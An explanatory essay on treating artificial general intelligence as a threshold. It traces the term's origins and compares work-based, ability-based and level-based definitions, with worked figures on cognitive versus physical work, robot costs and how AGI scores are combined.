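# Artificial general intelligence as a threshold: when AI could do most economically valuable cognitive work

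## What does it mean to treat general AI as a threshold?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Companies and forecasters often treat it as a threshold that AI systems will one day cross, with large consequences. They most often place the threshold at the point where AI could do most of the cognitive work that people do for pay. Cognitive work here means work that depends on thinking, deciding and communicating and doesn't require physically handling objects, which includes nearly all of a tax adviser's work but little of a roofer's.

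People disagree about whether any system has reached the threshold. OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, or was about to, with its model Astra. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser pointed out that by some older definitions the field reached AGI several years ago, while by others current systems still lack essential abilities. Both judgments can be correct because the term has never had a single meaning.

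### Narrow AI, general AI and the need for a word

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but its skill was useless outside chess. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the introduction to a 2005 book, Pennachin and Goertzel called such programs "narrow AI" and gave medical diagnosis, driving and theorem-proving as further examples. They contrasted these with a program that could solve many kinds of complex problems in many domains, learn from its surroundings and from teachers, and get better at unfamiliar types of problems with experience. They did not take "general" to mean unlimited, and noted that human intelligence is itself not all that general. People, for example, estimate probabilities badly in the abstract, but much better when the same problem is presented as a familiar social situation.

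The founders of AI wanted to build general intelligence from the start. Pennachin and Goertzel write that the difficulty of the problem drove most researchers to specialised work, on the assumption that solutions to narrow problems would eventually add up to general intelligence. They doubted this, because the best way to build one faculty in isolation is often a poor way to build it inside an integrated mind. Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s people thought anyone who talked about building real thinking machines was "a nutcase". By then "AI" had come to mean chess programs and diagnostic tools, so researchers who still wanted to build general intelligence needed another name for it.

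### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a conference paper about arms races between states with very advanced manufacturing. He meant AI systems that at least matched the human brain in complexity and speed, could acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could be used in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. His examples were running a mine or a factory, flying an aeroplane, analysing intelligence and planning a battle. The systems did not have to resemble a brain or be conscious, as long as they could take over the task.

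The term later appeared again, independently. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were looking for a title for their book. The working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". The inventor Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for a similar idea. Goertzel disliked that phrase because it implied that existing programs were "weak", which seemed unfair to Deep Blue, and because the philosopher John Searle had already used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds. "General intelligence" also recalled the g factor, the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

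The two inventions of the term had different purposes, and the difference persists. Gubrud cared about which human jobs a machine could fill, and OpenAI's 2018 Charter has a similar focus in its phrase "most economically valuable work". Goertzel's circle cared about how broadly a machine could solve problems and learn, as do later authors who define AGI by a list of mental abilities. The researchers who spread the term did not promise a clear threshold. In their introduction to a later volume on the foundations of the field, Wang and Goertzel treated the precise definition of AGI as one of the questions the field had to work out.

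### The choices behind any definition

Anyone who wants to judge whether a particular system is AGI has to settle several matters that a one-sentence definition usually leaves open.

The task basket is the set of tasks used to judge the system. It may contain all cognitive tasks, all paid tasks, or only paid tasks that involve no physical work. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) faults nearly every popular basket for leaving something out: economically valuable work excludes the rest of life, and cognitive tasks exclude physical ones such as walking. This is a fair objection to the word "general", but a weaker one against someone who chooses a smaller basket because they want to know what happens to paid work.

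The comparator is the group of people the system must match. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no clear reference point, because nobody has agreed on a distribution of tasks, a way of adding up abilities, or the time and resources each side may use. The choice of people greatly affects the verdict. A system that knows a little tax law would beat the median adult, who knows almost none, but would be useless to a tax firm. A system that matched the relevant expert in every field would have a range that no human has. The standard can also drift as better tools and education make people more capable, so *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) fixes the comparator at the median of today's humans.

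"Most" economically valuable cognitive work could mean 51 per cent of it or 95 per cent, and the share a system can do depends on whether one counts tasks, hours or wages. Some researchers prefer not to set a single cut-off. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues sorted systems into narrow and general, but Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected that generality comes in degrees and proposed five levels, the highest for a system that can do the full range of human cognitive tasks.

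Definitions of general AI tend to leave out reliability and cost. A model that completes a task once in two attempts has shown that it can do the task, but few employers would rely on it. Small differences in reliability compound over a long job. If a job has ten steps and an error at any step ruins it, a system that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time finishes about 60 per cent of jobs correctly, while one at 99 per cent finishes about 90 per cent (assuming that errors at different steps are independent). *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) criticises definitions based on breadth of tasks for "count[ing] outputs without counting costs". A system that needs $5,000 of computing to do what a clerk does for $50 may satisfy such a definition without changing how the clerk's work gets done.

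Autonomy is how much of a job the system does by itself. A person might give it a goal and collect the finished work a month later, or might have to split the job into pieces and check each one. The second case takes much more human labour, even if the final document is the same.

Finally, a definition can require a single system to do everything or allow a collection of specialized systems. The choice matters little to an employer if the work gets done, but it matters a good deal to a theory of intelligence. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* reports the objection that an ensemble of narrow capabilities is not obviously general intelligence. In practice, it is also hard to say what counts as one system, since a current language model can use other programs for tasks it does poorly.

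The table shows how four definitions settle some of these choices. METR's *AGI*, a short overview from a nonprofit that tests AI models, reserves the term for AI that automates work at an expert level. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) distinguishes AGI from "Replacement AI", which would make human labour economically obsolete.

| Definition | Task basket | Comparator | Share | Condition on cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
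| AGI, Gubrud | Industrial and military operations | The human intelligence otherwise needed | Essentially any phase | None |
| AGI, Genewein and colleagues | Cognitive tasks | Median person | Most | None |
| AGI, METR | Non-physical work, including months-long projects | Expert | Vast majority | None |
| Replacement AI, *A Definition of AGI* | All tasks, physical ones included | Human labour | Almost all | Cheaper than people |

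### Feasibility and adoption

Feasibility is whether AI could do a task, and adoption is whether anyone uses it for that task. For example, a language model might be able to write a correct reply to 98 in every 100 routine letters about claims that an insurance office receives. Even though the task is feasible for AI, the office may not have adopted AI for it and may still give the letters to its staff. The model may have no access to the old database that holds the customer records, the law may require a named employee to answer for each decision, or the manager may not have got round to changing anything.

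The border between feasibility and adoption depends on the choices above. If the two bad letters cost the firm more in complaints than it would save in wages, someone with a strict standard of reliability would say the task was never feasible. Adoption is also poor evidence of feasibility, because a firm can put a cheap chatbot on its help line that answers worse than the staff did.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish between technical capability, deployment and the transformation of society, and warn that the three may come at different times. Their RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which language models largely drafted under their direction, concludes that AGI is a family of related concepts with no single threshold. Most definitions of AGI concern feasibility, but others concern effects, such as the world economy growing by 10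 per cent a year, which might not occur until decades after the technology was ready. METR leaves open whether AGI would depress wages or cause mass unemployment, since this depends on the speed of adoption and regulatory barriers as well as capability.

### Uneven capability

AI systems do some things far better than any person and fail at others that people find easy, a pattern researchers often call jaggedness. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes "pockets" of high competence and "holes" of high error, and draws on a 2023 field experiment in which management consultants worked with AI. The AI substantially improved their performance on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. When tasks look alike, users may not be able to tell where the holes are, so a model that is very good on average can still be hard to use productively.

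People's abilities are uneven too, but people tend to notice their weaknesses and compensate. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) describes Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, working on a chess endgame problem. The agent had already loaded chess software that could have checked whether its proposed positions were valid, yet it failed repeatedly and kept using the same bad strategy. One case from early 2026 is weak evidence about later models, but it illustrates why a machine's high score on one task is a weaker guide to its performance on similar tasks than a person's score would be.

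AI improves faster on some tasks than on others, so the threshold covers a range of dates, depending on how many tasks a definition requires. If AI matched the comparator on every task at the same time, requiring half the tasks or all of them would give the same date. But in a made-up basket of 100 tasks, AI might match the comparator on 40 in year 1, another 30 in year 5, another 25 in year 12 and the last 5 in year 30. A definition that requires "more than half" of the tasks then gives year 5, "at least 90 per cent" gives year 12 and "every task" gives year 30. A stricter comparator or a higher standard of reliability moves all these dates again, by unequal amounts.

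By the time AI can do the slow tasks, it will have been far ahead on the quick ones for years. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks. Gubrud similarly wrote in 1997 that AI would probably evolve through unexpected forms, "bypassing human equivalence". So there may never be a system that merely equals a person. The threshold is still meaningful, just as adulthood is a useful concept without an exact onset. But a date for AGI is hard to interpret without knowing the definition behind it.

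### Superintelligence and consciousness

Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses people in virtually every domain. Genewein and colleagues require it to outperform tens of thousands of coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years, whereas their AGI need only be about as intelligent as a single person. The definitions in the table concern what a system can do, not whether it is conscious.

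People often confuse these ideas. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many who now speak of AGI mean superintelligence, or are wondering whether the machine has a soul. It helps to separate breadth from level of ability, as Musser does. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

### Two claims to test

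Treating AGI as a threshold means making two claims. The first is that there is a meaningful line. Sensible definitions must agree closely enough about which systems have crossed it for "before" and "after" to be useful terms. The second is that crossing the line matters, because cognitive work limits so much else. Gubrud made this second claim in the paper that introduced the term. He thought people, more than materials or technology, determined how much industry could produce and how large military operations could be, and had limited the pace of weapons development in the Cold War. People get tired, go home, make mistakes and resist being sent into senseless wars. If he was right, a general substitute for human thinking would raise the limits on production, research and military power. But if those limits come from energy, machinery, experiments or raw materials, it would achieve much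 less.

There might be a clear line even if crossing it has modest consequences, and AI might also have large consequences without one. Genewein and colleagues describe a version of the second case, which they call Cognitive Industrialization. They estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold each year. At a fourfold rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. Even if AI gained no new abilities, what it can already do would become a cheap commodity. The cognitive tasks that still needed people would then become bottlenecks, limiting total output however much cheap machine work was added.

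## What counts as most economically valuable work, and how much of it is cognitive?

The best-known definition of AGI in terms of work comes from OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Each part of that phrase is open to interpretation. Depending on the interpretation, a machine that could do nearly all the office work in the United States would either qualify as AGI or narrowly miss.

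### The Charter's wording

The words "highly autonomous" rule out tools that need a person at every step. When OpenAI changed its legal structure in 2019, co-founders Brockman and Sutskever wrote "automated systems" instead in *The OpenAI Mission*. Taken literally, this is a lower standard, since a payroll program is automated even though it only follows steps a programmer laid down. But they probably didn't mean to lower it, because they went on to imagine a system that works with minimal human input, such as a network of computerised doctors making excellent diagnoses.

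Autonomy depends partly on permission. A hospital may let a system propose prescriptions but require a doctor to sign each one. If the hospital dropped that rule, the same system would work alone. The rule is irrelevant if "highly autonomous" describes what a system is able to do, but if it describes how people actually run the system, a cautious company can stay below the threshold by keeping its staff in charge.

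To "outperform" humans, a machine must do better than they do, not just as well, but OpenAI did not say in what respect. Suppose a bookkeeping program makes exactly as many mistakes as a human bookkeeper and costs a hundredth as much. The program outperforms the bookkeeper on cost but not on accuracy. Some tasks, such as copying an address correctly, can't be done any better. Surveys of AI researchers avoid part of this difficulty by asking about high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task both better and more cheaply than human workers.

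On a plain reading, "economically valuable work" includes physical work such as roofing, nursing and driving, so a system that can only read and write could not do a large part of it. It is less clear whether the phrase covers unpaid work. Looking after one's own children earns nothing, but a family that hires a nanny pays for much the same activity. The phrase also doesn't specify a country, and the mix of work varies between countries. Farming employs about a quarter of the world's workers but very few Americans. Value can also mean something other than the value of work. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly once agreed on a test for AGI of $100 billion in profits.

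### Three other definitions built on work

Nils Nilsson, a computer scientist at Stanford, proposed a test of this kind thirteen years before the Charter. In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005), he suggested replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, with an "employment test". Programs would have to do the jobs people ordinarily do, and researchers could measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably, a lower standard than the Charter's "outperform". Nilsson recommended building general systems that people could teach, as an employer trains a new recruit, rather than writing a separate program for each occupation.

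The "drop-in remote worker" is a more recent idea that covers a narrower range of work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described it in *Situational Awareness* (2024) as an AI agent that joins a company much like a new employee. It goes through onboarding, messages colleagues, uses the company's software and works independently for weeks to finish a project. The definition includes only work a person could do from a computer at home, so it avoids the problem of physical work. However, it requires a high degree of autonomy, so a model that answers any single question brilliantly but loses track of a project after two days would not qualify.

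Transformative AI is defined by its effect. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined it in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. The system need not be general, so a narrow program that discovered a very cheap source of energy might qualify. A system able to do every office job might not qualify if laws kept it out of offices. The drawback of this definition is that people can only confirm such a transition once it is well under way. Karnofsky recognised that his definition left a lot to judgement, and he listed more specific conditions, any one of which would be enough. One was AI that could do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up the majority of full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of world wages.

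That condition is much more exact than the Charter's. It names a place, a date, a cost and two ways of counting.

### Counting "most"

The answer can depend heavily on whether work is counted by tasks, hours or wages. Suppose a company employs one accountant at $60 an hour and three cleaners at $20 an hour, all for the same number of hours. It lists nine tasks for the accountant and three for the cleaners. An AI system that could do everything the accountant does would cover 75 per cent of the tasks, 25 per cent of the hours and 50 per cent of the wages.

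Counting by tasks is the least reliable method, because the result depends on how someone wrote the list. If the personnel file had a single line for the accountant, "prepares the accounts", the AI's share would fall from 75 per cent to 25. Most research on AI and jobs uses O\*NET, a US government database that describes the tasks in each occupation. Market Business News' *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* reports that researchers checked it by interviewing 132 workers in six occupations. They condensed the workers' accounts into 202 task statements, 79 of which had no counterpart in the version of O\*NET they used. When they estimated exposure to AI from the new lists, some estimates rose and others fell. Six occupations are a small sample, but a difference this large is a good reason not to weight every line on a list equally.

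Counting hours is better than counting tasks, because a task that fills a morning counts for more than one that takes a minute, though it still treats an hour of surgery and an hour of watching a car park as equal amounts of work. A useful count also has to use the hours that people would need for the work, rather than the hours that AI spends on it. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, which reports on Anthropic's study of its own staff, AI agents at the company worked more hours than its human employees for the first time in March 2026. This doesn't mean that AI was doing most of the company's work, because an hour of an agent's time has no fixed relation to an hour of a person's, and the agents spent around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input.

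Wages are the closest measure of what is "economically valuable", since they are what someone pays for the work. But a wage reflects scarcity as well as usefulness. If a machine makes translation nearly free, translation will account for very little of the wage bill, however much people depend on it. So AI could take over one kind of work after another while its share of economic value, measured at the prices of the time, hardly changed. Karnofsky avoided this problem by using wages from a fixed date.

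Nilsson counted whole jobs. This is the strictest method if a job counts only when a machine can do all of it, because AI that could do nine-tenths of the tasks in every job would count as able to do no jobs.

### Frozen and moving baskets

Karnofsky's basket is fixed and contains only the work that people did in 2016. A moving basket contains whatever people do for pay at the time of the test. OpenAI did not say in the Charter which it meant, and over long periods the two differ enormously.

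American farming shows how much of an economy's work machines and other inputs can replace over time. The economic historian Stanley Lebergott estimated that about three-quarters of American workers were in farming in 1800. The share was about 40 per cent in 1900 and is below 2 per cent today. In 1800 the country had roughly 1.4 million farm workers for 5.3 million people, or one for every four. At that ratio, today's population of about 340 million would need around 90 million farm workers, and the country has fewer than 3 million. The comparison is crude, since diets and trade have changed and part of the reduction came from better seed and fertiliser. Even so, machines and other inputs have replaced well over nine-tenths of the farm labour that the methods of 1800 would require today, and farm labour was most of the work Americans did in 1800.

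A frozen basket of tasks can be a poor test of AGI if it is old enough, because specialised machines may gradually take over the work in it. The combine harvester took over harvesting work, for example, but nobody thinks it was AGI. Requiring a system to be "highly autonomous" excludes the combine harvester for now because it has a driver, but self-driving tractors already exist and don't seem to be generally intelligent either.

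People who left farming took up other work, much of it new. David Autor and colleagues found in *New Frontiers* (2024) that about 60 per cent of Americans employed in 2018 had kinds of job that did not exist in 1940. A moving basket includes new work as it appears, which keeps the test relevant but can make it impossible to pass. If firms always adopted machines as soon as they were good enough, people would be left with only the work that machines did badly, and AI could never outperform them at most of it. With a moving basket, AI can pass the test only while firms' adoption of machines lags behind what the machines can do, or once there is no work left for people to move to.

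AI companies offer a small example of how AI changes the tasks that make up a job. Anthropic's staff now give much of their routine programming to agents and spend some of the time this frees on what the company calls meta-work, which means setting up, directing and supervising AI systems. Business Today reports that meta-work rose from 10 per cent of interactive AI sessions in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent in spring 2026. Agents have made great progress measured against a programmer's tasks in 2018, but less against the tasks of 2026, because those include directing agents.

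Hochstein (2026), who writes about software failures, considers this an old pattern in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*. He draws on cognitive systems engineering, a field that grew out of safety science in the early 1980s, when computers were taking over the control of dangerous machinery. Its central idea is that automation changes the work people do and adds new tasks, but doesn't necessarily leave them with less to do. He finds in Anthropic's study that human attention has become the bottleneck. This is strong evidence that new tasks appear when AI arrives, but weak evidence that people will keep them, because supervising an agent is also cognitive work and later systems may do it better.

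The most useful basket of work for judging a claim about what AI can do is probably the work people do now, with the date stated. Forecasters can then check the claim later, and the basket is recent enough that earlier machines, such as tractors and looms, have not already taken over most of the work in it.

### How much work is cognitive?

A widely used estimate comes from *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (2020), in which the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman examined how much of the economy could continue during the Covid-19 lockdowns. They used O\*NET's survey answers for each occupation and ruled out home working wherever the answers showed, for example, that people worked outdoors every day or that operating vehicles or machinery was very important to the job. By this method, 37 per cent of US jobs could be done entirely at home, and these jobs paid 46 per cent of all wages.

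The ability to work from home is an imperfect proxy for cognitive work. Dingel and Neiman classified whole occupations, so their figures leave out a surgeon's reading, planning and paperwork because surgery needs an operating theatre. The figures do apply directly to the drop-in remote worker. A perfect one could fill 37 per cent of American jobs, which account for 46 per cent of wages. That is less than half by either measure, but it could also do many of the desk tasks in the remaining jobs, so its full share of the work would be larger.

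Including those tasks means looking inside jobs, which Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) does for physical work. It defines robots as autonomous physical machines that sense and act. According to Dagens PS's *Robotar kan ta över fler arbetsuppgifter*, the study covers about 900 occupations and 19,000 tasks, and the researchers used Anthropic's model Claude to help judge what today's robots can do. Each task gets a grade from 0 to 3, based on how much someone would have to adapt the surroundings for a robot to do it. Grade 0 means that no current robot can do the task, grade 1 that a robot can do it only in a place built for the purpose, such as an assembly line, and grade 3 that a robot can do it even somewhere as disorderly as a public street.

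El Español's *El muro de los costes* (2026) reports that physical tasks take up 46 per cent of the hours Americans work, and cognitive and interpersonal tasks take up the other 54 per cent. It also reports that robots can do 74 per cent of the physical work, or 34 per cent of all hours.

The figure of 74 per cent is less impressive because the index is a judgement about feasibility and the figure includes the half of all physical work (49.8 per cent) that has grade 1. Another 26.3 per cent has grade 0, which leaves about 24 per cent that robots can do in places not built for them, or around 11 per cent of all working hours. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, adds that most robot demonstrations involve machines tuned to one task in one setting, and that people should not assume the skill carries over without evidence. It also estimates that robots are 3 to 10 times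 slower than people, though a robot that works 20 hours a day makes up for some of this.

A second index, from *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026), gives some support to the overall pattern. It compares 16 robot capabilities with 52 human abilities and scores 774 occupations. It also finds more exposure in jobs with lower pay and educational requirements, the reverse of the pattern for language models. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both studies rely on O\*NET and use a language model as a judge. The second study presents its scores as an upper bound on where physical automation could affect work.

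### The price of robots

Even when the technology can do the work, cost limits the adoption of robots far more than that of software. According to Anthropic, robots are cost-competitive with people for just 0.3 per cent of job tasks. Hand packing is one of the few jobs where a robot is already cheaper, at $45,400 a year against $49,000 for a person, El Español reports. For welders, cleaners and dishwashers, automation costs between 3.8 and almost 6 times as much as employing someone.

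Robot prices have historically fallen by about 3 per cent a year. At that pace, Anthropic expects the competitive share to reach 10 per cent in 40 years. It would take this long because the cost gap is large. If wages stayed the same, a robot that costs 3.8 times as much as a worker would take about 44 years to become as cheap as the worker. The projection would be wrong if better AI made robots much cheaper or more versatile, and we can't tell from past prices whether that will happen.

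Robots' abilities have also grown slowly. Each year they have become able to do about 2 per cent of the physical work they previously couldn't. At that rate, half of the physical work they can't do now would still be beyond their abilities in 34 years.

Anthropic also combines robots with language models and finds that about 80 per cent of work, by time, is exposed to one or the other. With language models alone, the share is about half. In transport and logistics, exposure is below 15 per cent with language models alone and close to 90 per cent with robots included. The remaining fifth of all work is highly interpersonal or needs physical skills that robots lack, and nursing and general repairs are typical. At most 12 percentage points of that fifth (46 minus 34) can be physical work that robots can't do, so at least 7 points must be work with no physical component, such as parts of social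 work.

Under the usual measure, which Tyna Eloundou and colleagues introduced in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), a task is "exposed" if a language model could at least halve the time it takes. A report that takes a person two hours without AI and one hour with it is fully exposed, though somebody still spends an hour on it. Many exposed tasks are also still done without AI. In an earlier study of the labour market, Anthropic estimated that 94 per cent of tasks in computing and mathematics were within the theoretical reach of language models, while actual use of Claude covered 33 per cent. So the figure of 80 per cent does not mean that machines could replace people in four-fifths of their working time.

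### Nine-tenths of cognitive work

Suppose AI could do 90 per cent of all cognitive and interpersonal work in the United States, to a standard that satisfied everyone, but no physical work. Cognitive and interpersonal work makes up 54 per cent of hours, so the system would do 48.6 per cent of all work by hours, just short of the Charter's "most". It would need to do almost 93 per cent of cognitive and interpersonal work to reach half of the total.

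Counting by wages reverses the result. The system would pass 50 per cent if an average hour of cognitive work paid at least about 7 per cent more than an average hour of physical work, and the actual difference is almost certainly larger. In Dingel and Neiman's figures, jobs that people can do from home pay about 45 per cent more than other jobs. If cognitive work had the same premium over physical work, it would earn 63 per cent of wages, and the system would do about 57 per cent of all work by value. El Español reports a wider gap, with workers earning $22.88 an hour in jobs highly exposed to robots and $52.97 in unexposed jobs, but these groups are at opposite ends of the exposure scale.

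The answer also changes if robots count towards the total. The Charter uses the plural "systems", which seems to allow a collection of different machines. The table shows three ways of adding today's robots to the imaginary AI.

| What the machines do | Share of US working hours |
|---|---|
| Nine-tenths of cognitive and interpersonal work | 48.6% |
| The same, plus physical work that robots do at a competitive cost | 48.9% |
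| The same, plus physical work that robots do outside purpose-built settings | about 60% |
| The same, plus all physical work that robots can do | about 83% |

The AI has the same capabilities in every row. Whether a system that includes it does "most" work depends on whether a robot has to be affordable and whether someone may rebuild the workplace around it. A definition limited to cognitive work, such as METR's, would count the AI without any robots if nine-tenths is a "vast majority" and the AI could also handle projects lasting months.

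Since the result is so sensitive, there is little point in arguing over whether such a system has reached the Charter's threshold. An economy in which AI could do 48.6 per cent of the work would barely differ from one in which it could do 50 per cent. Writers should instead state the share of cognitive work if they care about office jobs, research or software, or the share of all work if they care about the whole economy, along with the method of counting.

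### Can cognitive work be separated from physical work?

All these sums assume that work can be sorted into cognitive and physical. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, listed the belief that intelligence is all in the brain as a fallacy. She pointed to research suggesting that the brain structures behind thinking are closely linked to those behind sensing and movement, and that people draw on bodily experience even in abstract thought. If she is right, a machine without a body may lack something people use in ordinary reasoning, and cognitive ability may not be a separate thing that AI can master first.

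The best reply is that a definition based on work only has to sort tasks. A tax return is a document, and the client does not care whether its preparer first understood balance by learning to walk. Human thought may well depend on having a body, but that doesn't mean every system that can prepare a correct tax return needs one. Programs without bodies already write usable software and translate contracts, which would be hard to explain if all cognitive tasks needed physical experience.

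The reply is weaker for tasks that mix the two. A mechanic listens to an engine, feels how loose a joint is and decides what to replace. Classifying this task as either physical or cognitive leaves out part of it, so the split between 46 and 54 per cent is approximate. Some of the physical hours include thinking that AI could take over. For instance, it could examine the engine through a phone camera and tell a less experienced mechanic what to do. Some of the cognitive and interpersonal hours also need a person in the room.

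Recent robotics gives Mitchell's view some support. Epoch AI reports that developers now usually teach robots to handle objects by adapting models that have already had large-scale training, often on images and text. Ability in one area seems to help in the other. Better AI for cognitive work could therefore also speed up progress on the physical 46 per cent, which would make the cognitive threshold matter more, though a better model alone would not remove the cost of the machinery.

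## How do definitions based on mental abilities and on learning work?

A definition based on paid work gives a different result when jobs or wages change. Many researchers instead define general AI by a system's mental abilities or by how efficiently it learns, whether or not anyone would pay for what it can do. Shane Legg, who suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel, has co-written three such proposals since 2007, and they have little in common.

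### Levels of AGI

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold with a grid. They rate a system on performance, meaning how well it does a task compared with people, and on generality, meaning the range of tasks it does that well. Performance has six levels and generality has two, narrow and general.

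| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator | People doing small online tasks through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
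| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

A general system is rated at a level if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and asking for help when needed. Morris and colleagues thought ChatGPT wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level in 2023 but was worse at most other tasks, such as mathematics, so they placed it at level 1. They considered the definition in OpenAI's Charter closest to level 4 and most other definitions closest to level 2.

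The percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill. To rate a system's written English, a tester would compare it with literate, fluent English speakers. This makes "Competent AGI" much more demanding than it sounds, because the comparison group changes with each task. A system at the 50th percentile would have to match the median tax adviser at tax, the median radiologist at reading scans and the median Thai translator at translation.

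The paper does not always apply this standard. It rates the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures were better than most people could draw, but the definition calls for a comparison with people who can draw well, and most people can't. The paper describes its ratings as approximate.

Autonomy has its own scale, which runs from 0 (a person does everything) through AI as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator and an expert, up to 5 (a fully autonomous agent). A higher level of AGI makes higher autonomy practical but doesn't require it. For example, a driving school might still want to teach in ordinary cars even if perfect self-driving cars were available. Because the scales are separate, a system's level of AGI doesn't depend on how much freedom its owner gives it, as it could under the Charter's phrase "highly autonomous".

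The framework does not include a test. Morris and colleagues did not say which tasks count or what share of them a system must pass, though they expected the share to be very high and probably below 100 per cent. Two testers could therefore agree on all of a system's results and still give it different levels. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) groups the framework with definitions that start from seemingly neutral aims, in this case a common language for measuring progress. But choosing the tasks neutrally would be hard, because Morris and colleagues want tasks that people value, and people value different things.

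### Ten abilities from the study of human intelligence

*A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks and more than thirty co-authors published in October 2025, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from psychology and supplies tests for them.

For over a century, psychologists have given people many mental tests and looked for scores that tend to rise and fall together. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model organises the findings into a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and narrow ones such as scanning a picture for a detail at the bottom. Most of the major individual intelligence tests now follow the model to some extent.

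Hendrycks and his co-authors derived ten broad abilities from the model and made each worth 10 points, so that a score of 100 per cent means AGI. They scored two OpenAI models as follows.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
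| Mathematics | Solve a problem in probability | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
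| Auditory processing | Write down what a speaker says | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles quickly with a mouse | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Ten of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero. Another 13 came from reasoning and mathematics. These scores illustrate the method but don't describe the systems of late 2026.

Both models scored zero for storing new information over the long term. A new employee spends the first month learning names, unwritten rules and what went wrong last time. A model that can't store anything has to be given all of this again every session. Developers work around this by giving models a very large context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) or by letting them search saved documents. *A Definition of AGI* calls such workarounds "capability contortions" and predicts that they will fail on tasks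 that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

An employer could reasonably reply that people keep notes too, and that it doesn't matter where a system stores what it learns if it can use it later. For paid work, this seems right. But notes help only if the system writes down the right things and finds them when they matter, and much of what people learn on the job is hard to write down. Long projects can test whether notes are good enough.

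### How an average hides a zero

The total of 57 per cent is an average of equally weighted scores. An imaginary system with full marks on nine abilities and zero on memory storage would therefore get the same total, 90 per cent, as one that scores 90 per cent on all ten.

| Way of combining the ten scores | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 90% | 90% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 90% |
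| Lowest score | 0% | 90% |

The average makes the two systems look equal, although one of them forgets everything it is told. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) uses a method closer to the one in the last row. It scores each family of abilities by the system's worst result on any set of tests in that family, and a system reaches a level only if it passes a threshold in every family.

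These stricter methods also have problems. GPT-5 scores 0 per cent on both the geometric mean and the lowest score. If it had earned 1 per cent of the marks for memory storage, its geometric mean would have risen to 39 per cent, which is far too large an increase for so small an improvement. The lowest score is less erratic, but it ignores progress in all other abilities, and a single badly designed test can give a good system a low score.

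The right way to combine the scores depends on whether strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. An average assumes that it always can, point for point. Yet *A Definition of AGI* compares a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, which is an argument against averaging. The paper acknowledges this problem, warning that a system with a total of 90 per cent and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and recommends publishing all ten scores.

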